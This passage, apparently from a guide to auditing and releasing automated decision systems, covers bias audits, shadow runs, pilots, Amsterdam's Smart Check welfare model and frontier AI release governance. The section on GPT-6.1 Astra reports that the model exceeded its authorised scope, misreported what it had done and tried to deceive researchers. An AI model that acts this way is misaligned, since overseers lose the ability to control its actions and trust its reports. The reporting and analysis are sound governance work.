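The log may have been false from the start, so she also needs a source that the employer doesn't control. She could ask 50 applicants, found through the job centre and a trade union, to show her the letters they received. If the log gives the wrong outcome for 5% of applicants like them, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If it is wrong for only 1%, her chance falls to 39%.

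### How far a few false records can move a result

Even a small share of false records can make a bias audit inconclusive. Suppose the log shows that the system selected 40% of group A and 50% of group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. If up to 5% of the recorded outcomes in each group may be false, the true rates could be anywhere from 35% to 45% for A and from 45% to 55% for B. The true ratio then lies between

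$$\frac{0.40 - 0.05}{0.50 + 0.05} = 0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.40 + 0.05}{0.50 - 0.05} = 1.00$$

The system might treat the two groups equally or fall far short of the four-fifths rule, so the audit settles very little. The range narrows as the possible share of false records falls:

| False outcomes in each group, at most | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
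| 2% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink as more people apply. If 5% of the records may be false, the range is as wide with a million applications as with a thousand. This uncertainty is in addition to the uncertainty about applicants whose group is unknown.

The extremes assume that all the errors in a group point the same way. Careless mistakes usually partly cancel out, so the true ratio would probably be closer to 0.80. But the employer can't count on this if its software misreads foreign CVs more often than others, or if someone altered the log to make the system look fair.

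A clearer result can survive more errors. If *a* is the lower selection rate and *b* the higher one, a ratio above 0.8 remains above it as long as the share of false outcomes in each group is less than

$$\frac{a - 0.8b}{1.8}$$

With rates of 46% and 50%, the ratio is 0.92, and the system still passes if fewer than 3.3% of outcomes are false. For a system that fails, the same calculation with the sign reversed gives the share of false outcomes needed to change the verdict. With rates of 30% and 50%, more than 5.5% of outcomes would have to be false before the true ratio could reach 0.8.

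The expert can find out which case applies by comparing random records with the letters applicants received. If she checks 300 records from each group and finds no false outcomes, then by the rule of three, the rate of false outcomes in each group is probably no more than about 1%. That is enough to support the results of 0.92 and 0.60, but it can't show whether a system with a measured ratio of 0.80 passes, so the employer should investigate that system as if it had failed.

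## Trying the system on real cases before full use

A shadow run and a pilot can show how a system handles current applications and how people respond to its decisions, which tests on a fixed set of cases can't. In a *shadow run*, the system assesses real applications as they arrive, but recruiters make every decision without seeing its assessments. In a *pilot*, the system's decisions take effect, but only for a limited number of people and a limited time. The shadow run should come first, because nobody loses a job opportunity at that stage if the system performs badly.

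### What a shadow run can find

Hospitals call shadow runs "silent trials". Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial that exposed a serious fault in a model. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On old cases, it scored 0.90 for ranking kidneys by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team then ran it on 523 kidneys from new patients, while doctors who couldn't see its predictions treated the children as usual. The score fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney.

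The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the old data. Adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new ones to JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. The team retrained the model and ran it silently on a second group of new patients, where it scored 0.91.

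A shadow run can also show that a test relied on information nobody has at the time of the decision. *DEPLOYR* (2023) warns about choosing test cases using facts that emerge only later. For example, the employer's tests might have left out everyone who later withdrew their application, but when an application arrives, nobody knows whether the applicant will withdraw.

In an experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults in upgraded AI components, and shadow running found the other 40%. One kind of fault, unstable retrying of failed actions, appeared only under live timing.

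Over twelve weeks, the employer's system would propose about 2,400 rejections. When the recruiter and the system disagree, someone who hasn't seen either decision should judge the case. That person should also judge a sample of the cases where they agree, since both may wrongly reject carers. The employer should also count the applications that the system failed to open or processed too late.

A long shadow run delays help when the system is meant to provide it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, but only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance under the existing process. The model would have directed help to 17 people whom that process missed. Waiting does much less harm when the system is used to reject or investigate people.

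### What only a pilot can show

In a shadow run, people don't see the system's verdicts, so they can't react to them. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) said this is one reason shadow runs can't evaluate products that depend on users' responses. The employer's shadow run wouldn't show whether recruiters approve held rejections too readily, whether applicants find the appeal process, or whether older people stop applying.

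A system can also predict an outcome accurately without helping to improve it. The homelessness team planned a randomised trial after its shadow run because correctly identifying people at risk doesn't show that rental assistance would keep them housed.

*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, recommends settling a pilot's users, scope, review rules and method of comparison before it starts. The employer could limit its pilot to warehouse jobs, where it can undo a wrong rejection. Even if the pilot went well, the employer would then learn little about how the system handles applications from nurses. If it ran the pilot in a quiet month, it would also learn little about how the system performs in a busy January.

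### Keeping the old process for comparison

During the pilot, the employer should assign each warehouse application at random to the system or to recruiters working as before. If the system handled every application, the employer couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the system or from the applicants. Last year's figures are a poor comparison, because a factory closure nearby could change who applies. People should then re-read letters from both processes without knowing which one produced them.

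The number of letters they need to re-read depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. If *a* and *b* are the shares of bad letters under the two processes, the number from each process is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{a(1-a) + b(1-b)}{(a-b)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with the usual 5% significance test. By the earlier estimates, about 1% of the rejection letters that go out under the new system would be bad, after all the checks. At ten minutes a letter, the work would be:

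| Bad letters under the old process | Letters to re-read from each process | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 420 | 140 |
| 2% | about 2,300 | 770 |
| 1.5% | about 7,700 | 2,600 |

The last row requires more letters than the employer sends in a year. A pilot like this can show that the system is much better or much worse than recruiters, but not whether it is slightly better or slightly worse.

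### Stopping rules

A *stopping rule* sets in advance what result will end the pilot. Without one, a team that has spent a year on a system can keep finding reasons to extend the pilot.

Some events should stop the pilot the same day, such as a letter going to the wrong person or a held rejection going out before anyone has read it. Other problems show up only across many letters. The employer could have people re-read 200 randomly chosen letters over the course of the pilot and stop if six are bad. If 1% of all letters are bad, as expected, the chance of stopping by mistake is less than 2%, and if 4% are bad, the chance of stopping is about 81%.

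The employer can apply this rule after every letter without causing more false alarms, because the count can only rise towards six. Repeated significance tests do cause more false alarms. Testing for a difference between two groups ten times during a pilot, at the 5% level each time, gives about a 19% chance of at least one. The employer may accept some false alarms, since a needless pause delays the pilot by a few weeks. But it shouldn't end the pilot early because the first results look good.

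The rule should name a person who can switch the system off without asking the project team. It should also set out what happens to people the system has already rejected. If the sixth bad letter turns up in week nine, recruiters should re-read all the letters from the first nine weeks while those applicants can still get a job.

### Amsterdam's plan for welfare checks

Amsterdam put Smart Check through both kinds of trial and let journalists examine the results. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

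The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. None referred directly to gender or ethnic background. The designers also avoided postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could still clear it.

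Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than 50% of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, and they may also have reflected caseworkers' prejudices.

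That difference could make the scores far too high. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem when half of all cases had one. If only 7% of real applications had a problem, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. The city would have needed to raise the threshold to about 0.94 for it to still mean a 56% chance.

### The Participation Council's advice

Deloitte consultants and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

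The council objected to treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the roughly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, although the model was also meant to detect honest mistakes.

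The council had asked the city to stop the project. The city continued, but it removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, describes the council's input as valuable, but shortening the list of variables didn't address the council's point about proportionality. Members of the elected city council learned about the project only in March 2023, when the city was about to start the pilot.

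### The first model's errors

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a shadow run. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model, where a "positive" is an application worth investigating:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
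| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, which was higher for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

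Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were not worth investigating, which was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. The base rates, meaning the shares that were worth investigating, were therefore about 60% and 47%. The measures disagree because of this difference. Both base rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the table covers an unusually problematic set of applications.

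The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. Measured by the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

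The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they introduce a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### A repair that looked successful

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from everyone else. Among applications not worth investigating, it did the reverse. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, and in internal tests the system was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

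But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the extra risk of a wrong flag for full-time parents. The city hadn't checked whether having children made a difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal figures for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

Before the pilot, the city announced in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public Algorithm Register, that the model chose applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still listed these advantages in September 2025, when it gave the model's status as "Out of use".

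Lighthouse Reports received results from three datasets, from the original training and testing, the first trial and the pilot. The reweighted model therefore seems to have been first run on new cases in the pilot, when its mistakes could lead to real investigations. Kwong's team had first run its repaired model silently on new patients. A second shadow run might have shown Amsterdam the new problems without sending investigators to anyone's home.

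### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a pilot that Lighthouse Reports dates from June to August 2023, though the city's own pages give an April start. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

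The journalists suspect that the threshold was too low, which fits the difference between the training data and real applications. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed to it. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from 0.92 to 1.61, so there might be no real difference. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47, which only just excludes equal rates.

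The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

A human baseline would have helped to settle this disagreement, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening. The Pulitzer Center story mentions a person reviewing the same applications, which may refer to the staff who checked the model's flags. Those staff already knew the model's decisions, so their checks couldn't show what caseworkers would have done alone. The new bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' old one, and without a baseline nobody could tell whether the model was worse than the caseworkers or about the same.

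In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager, Paul de Koning, would have liked about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed in April 2024 to end the project, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024.

### What the journalists could check

Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' data, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The city could have supplied false numbers, but the journalists saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports.

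The city also couldn't reproduce some of its own work, including the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding, though they led to the same conclusions. The direction of the biases is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. The arrangement is still worth copying when outside reviewers can't legally see personal records, especially if they can also check a few cases independently.

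### Three ways to read the result

The review arguably worked, because the city tried the system on a limited number of people and stopped when it couldn't rule out discrimination. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Without the pilot, it would have relied on internal tests in which the model looked accurate and fair.

Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, would continue with the model only if it could be certain that the model would not discriminate. No pilot could provide that certainty, and the city didn't hold its caseworkers to the same standard. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a decision to return to a biased process. In a 2024 draft letter, the city listed a second-person check on every decision and optional training among its safeguards against bias, but neither measures whether the bias has gone.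 A rule that compared the model with caseworkers would have been fairer, but the city no longer had the figures to apply one.

Others think the review failed because the city ignored a correct objection for 20 months. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. The results give her some support, though the size of the bias is uncertain here too. The objection about proportionality is stronger because it didn't depend on the results. Even a perfectly unbiased model would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of problems. The city should have answered that objection before the pilot.

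The third reading is that the aim was wrong. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. City council member Elisabeth IJmker and a colleague discussed whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts suggests that preventing fraud may be a better use of money than maintaining such a system properly, though she thinks algorithms could work in some cases.

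The aim also determines how a mistake affects people. A false alarm from the homelessness model might give rental assistance to someone who would have managed without it, while a false alarm from Smart Check could send an investigator to someone's home.

The pilot is good evidence that this version of Smart Check wasn't ready, but it can't show whether the priority should be helping people claim benefits or checking whether they are eligible.

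## Making and recording the release decision

After a review, the organisation releases the system, releases it with conditions, delays it or abandons it. The findings alone rarely settle the choice, because someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. That decision is easier to make honestly if the organisation has written down part of the answer before it sees the results.

### Thresholds set in advance

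Suppose 8,000 of the invented employer's 10,000 proposed rejections are for warehouse jobs, and the rest are for nurses and other clinic staff. The directors set four thresholds in January and get the results in June:

| Measure | Threshold set in January | Result in June | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rejection letters for warehouse jobs | Top of the plausible range below 3%, and no worse than recruiters | 5 of 420 (1.2%, at most about 2.8%); recruiters 17 of 420 (4.0%) | Release |
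| Impact ratio for each job | If below 0.8, recruiters decide | Warehouse 1.00, nurses 0.60 | Delay for clinic jobs |
| Blind testers who finish the form | At least 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Release |
| Permission to edit records | None if testers can open any record outside recruitment | Testers opened a payroll file | Abandon editing |

One review can therefore produce different outcomes for different parts of a system. If the directors had to give a single verdict, they might release the system for nurses because it did well in the warehouse.

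A threshold has to be worded precisely enough to settle whether it has been met. If the first one had been "no more than 2% bad letters", the project team could have cited the estimate of 1.2% to argue that it was met, and a critic could have cited the upper limit of 2.8% to argue that it wasn't. A threshold also has to be achievable, unlike Amsterdam's demand for certainty that its welfare model wouldn't discriminate.

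The employer may have good reasons to change a threshold after January, but it should record the old value, the new value and the reason. A team whose result is 0.78 can easily persuade itself that 0.75 was always the sensible threshold.

### Limits and trade-offs

Some thresholds are *limits*, which no benefit can outweigh. The employer could decide never to send a rejection without a way to appeal, even if appeals used up all the time the system saved. Limits make most sense for very severe or irreversible harms. An organisation should set only a few, because staff who see it break one will expect it to break the others.

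OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets limits for three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of them, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company can't set aside this requirement for profit, but it writes the standard itself.

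In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model got this far, so the revision was not a surprise. But when a company rewrites a limit just as a model reaches it, outsiders can't tell from the timing alone whether the company is supplying the missing standard or loosening the rule, so they have to compare the old and new texts.

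Most decisions depend on a trade-off rather than a limit. In its warehouse recruitment, the employer would send about 7,700 rejection letters a year. About 90 of them would be bad with the system, compared with about 310 at the recruiters' error rate. But an unknown number of older people may stop applying because of the system. No formula can combine these two effects, so the directors have to weigh them and give their reasons.

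### A one-page decision record

The employer's record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 20 June | Release with conditions for warehouse jobs; delay for clinic jobs; abandon editing of records |
| Version | Model, prompt and checks as tested in May |
| Conditions | A recruiter reads every held rejection, with no more than 15 files per recruiter per day |
| Findings | 5 of 420 letters bad, against 17 of 420 from recruiters; impact ratio of 0.60 for nurses, cause unknown; recruiters approved 25 of 100 planted bad rejections |
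| Remaining harms | About 90 warehouse applicants wrongly rejected each year (plausible range 30 to 210); older people who don't apply, number unknown; form not tested with speech-recognition software |
| Dissent | The job-centre adviser wants recruiters to make all rejections, because nobody has counted the older people who stay away |
| Reply to the dissent | The directors will compare applicants' ages with local labour statistics every three months |
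| Who accepted the risk | The operations director, who did not run the project and can switch the system off |
| What reopens the review | A new model, prompt, permission or type of job; six bad letters in any 200 re-read; an impact ratio below 0.8; otherwise 20 June next year |
| Appeals | Each letter states the fact that counted against the applicant and gives a phone number and email address. A recruiter new to the case replies within five working days. Anyone wrongly rejected joins the next week's interviews |

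The adviser should write her own dissent, or at least approve the wording. Otherwise the directors could shorten it to "some concern about older applicants", which is much easier to dismiss. If older applicants do disappear, the next review can start from her reasons.

If 3% of rejected warehouse applicants appeal, recruiters will need about 39 hours a year to read the cases. If nobody has appealed after three months, someone should ring the number in the letter to see whether anyone answers.

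OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 also requires a record of why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. For its most capable models, the company decides every six months whether to update its report. It may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Skipping the update saves work, but customers may keep using the older model long afterward.

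### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members and chair and makes the final decision, without having to wait for the group. A committee of the board of directors can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

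The May 2026 document kept these roles by referring readers to the 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach. It also gave the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risks for EU purposes. OpenAI was revising the 2025 framework in August, so the current version may differ from this description.

Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made such decisions and had to share them with the board and with the trust that elects some of its directors. Involving a second person gives some protection against one executive's haste. But at both companies the decision-makers worked for the company that would earn money from the release, and no outsider could veto it.

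Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting the government block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. Lifland (2026) agrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

The employer can divide the power more simply by requiring the operations director to get the outside expert's written confirmation that the tests followed the January plan before launching. The expert could then block a launch but not order one.

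### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

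Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. It was also expected to be much better at working without human help. Greater independence makes the two failures more serious, because an agent's own report may be the only account of what it did unsupervised.

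Much of the reasoning is still unknown. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two failings. He welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the released information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard for release.

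Baronchelli compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision, but it also shows that AI lacks independent safety tests like the brake tests carmakers have to pass.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The release alone doesn't show that the company fixed the causes of the two failures. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. Good results on new tests of the same behaviour would be much better evidence of a fix.

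Earlier in the year, in July, OpenAI's agents were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The breach prompted that pause, so GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of tests stopping a release before any customer used the product.

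### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays, which news stories didn't always keep apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay to training. The essay itself describes four measures:

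- Anthropic put off *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

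According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic chose the first delay because it wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, not because of a safety or security incident. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Being satisfied is a judgement, so outsiders can't predict what result would end the delay.

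Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both can be right, because a delay can hurt one company while barely slowing the technology. The delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, so the best test of it will be whether those have improved when training starts.

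### Pressure from competitors

Reviewers at these companies work under a fast release schedule. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in the same month that it cancelled GPT-6.1. Safeguards also use resources that could go into the next product. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, an expense that a rival can avoid by not monitoring.

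The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

The last condition prevents two companies that both follow the rule from taking turns weakening their safeguards below each other's. But it also lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60%. OpenAI could reduce its rate to 65% and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent that reduction, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

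In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also raise standards. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. It is plausible for practices that attract staff, but less so for ones that mainly cost money.

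Shared rules would reduce the pressure more reliably, because no company would fall behind competitors by following them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

### Use inside the company before the review ends

Holding back a release doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can pose unacceptable risks, and that merely storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. Internal use can go on for months before a public release. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later.

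By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was treating research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. The employer needs the same separation on a smaller scale. If recruiters start using the hiring model in March to clear the backlog, applicants will receive real rejections three months before the directors decide whether to release it.

One proposal is a fixed testing period before internal use. In the version by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, it would work as follows:

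1. The developer files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor.
2. For a set number of days, staff may use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
3. The developer may keep training the model during the wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident.

The fingerprint prevents the company from testing one version and using another. Annawang would let training continue partly because developers might otherwise submit fewer versions for testing. The period might need to grow because problems with memory, long tasks or large groups of agents take longer to appear.

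Ten days is short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes an EU code of practice that describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods. Anthropic's 14-day wait contains only ten business days and covers only capabilities research. Amodei has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days for that kind of use.

Critics object that even those waits would slow AI development only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent. A 60-day wait postponed that date by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the wait is more useful for testing than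 for slowing development.

A related proposal is to cap the share of its computing power that a company can use to make AI more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and presents combining the two as ideal.

Waiting also has a drawback for safety, because staff who use a model every day may notice problems that the tests miss. Nor does a fixed period guarantee thorough testing. A company could run two weak tests on the first day and none on the other 13, so the auditor should also record what the company tested.

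Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to be public for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, also wants companies to use only released models for internal research. Millions of users would find problems that a few hundred testers miss. But those users would also be the first people harmed, so a rule like this needs a testing period before public release.

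### When review costs more than it saves

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against withholding models from the public while companies use them internally. Outside researchers then can't study the most capable systems, defenders can't use them, and society has less time to adapt. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

It also admits that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release helps rivals speed up their own AI research. It recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. This is a good reason to review models before staff use them, rather than to skip the review.

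For the employer, the objection is that the review uses up most of the time the system saves in its first year. Recruiters would need about 1,330 hours a year to read all 8,000 warehouse applications that the system proposes to reject. With the system, they need about 250 hours for holds and 39 for appeals, which saves roughly 1,050. But labelling the test cases and re-reading letters from the pilot took about 850 hours. The employer gains only about 200 hours in the first year, and it also has to pay the supplier and the outside expert. If it repeated the whole review after each of two model changes a year, it would lose time.

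The employer doesn't need to repeat most of that work after every change. After a model change, it can start by reading the 80 old applications whose verdicts changed, which takes about 13 hours. If the system still saves no money after the cost of review, the employer should keep its recruiters.

Counting only staff hours also leaves out the harm to applicants. Without any checks, about 400 warehouse applicants a year would be wrongly rejected, compared with about 90 under the reviewed system. The review, holds and appeals together take about 1,140 hours in the first year, or less than four hours for each wrongful rejection avoided. Because the employer pays for those hours but applicants bear the harm of mistakes, a decision based only on the employer's costs will favour too little review.

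Sometimes, though, more review does less good than launching on time. If the employer delays the launch by two weeks, it loses about 40 hours that the system would have saved. If the extra testing has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would wrongly reject 40 people over the next year, it spares four people on average, or one for every ten hours lost. If the chance is only 1%, it spares one person for every 100 hours lost, and the employer would probably help more applicants by launching on time and having recruiters spend those 40 hours reading held rejections more carefully.
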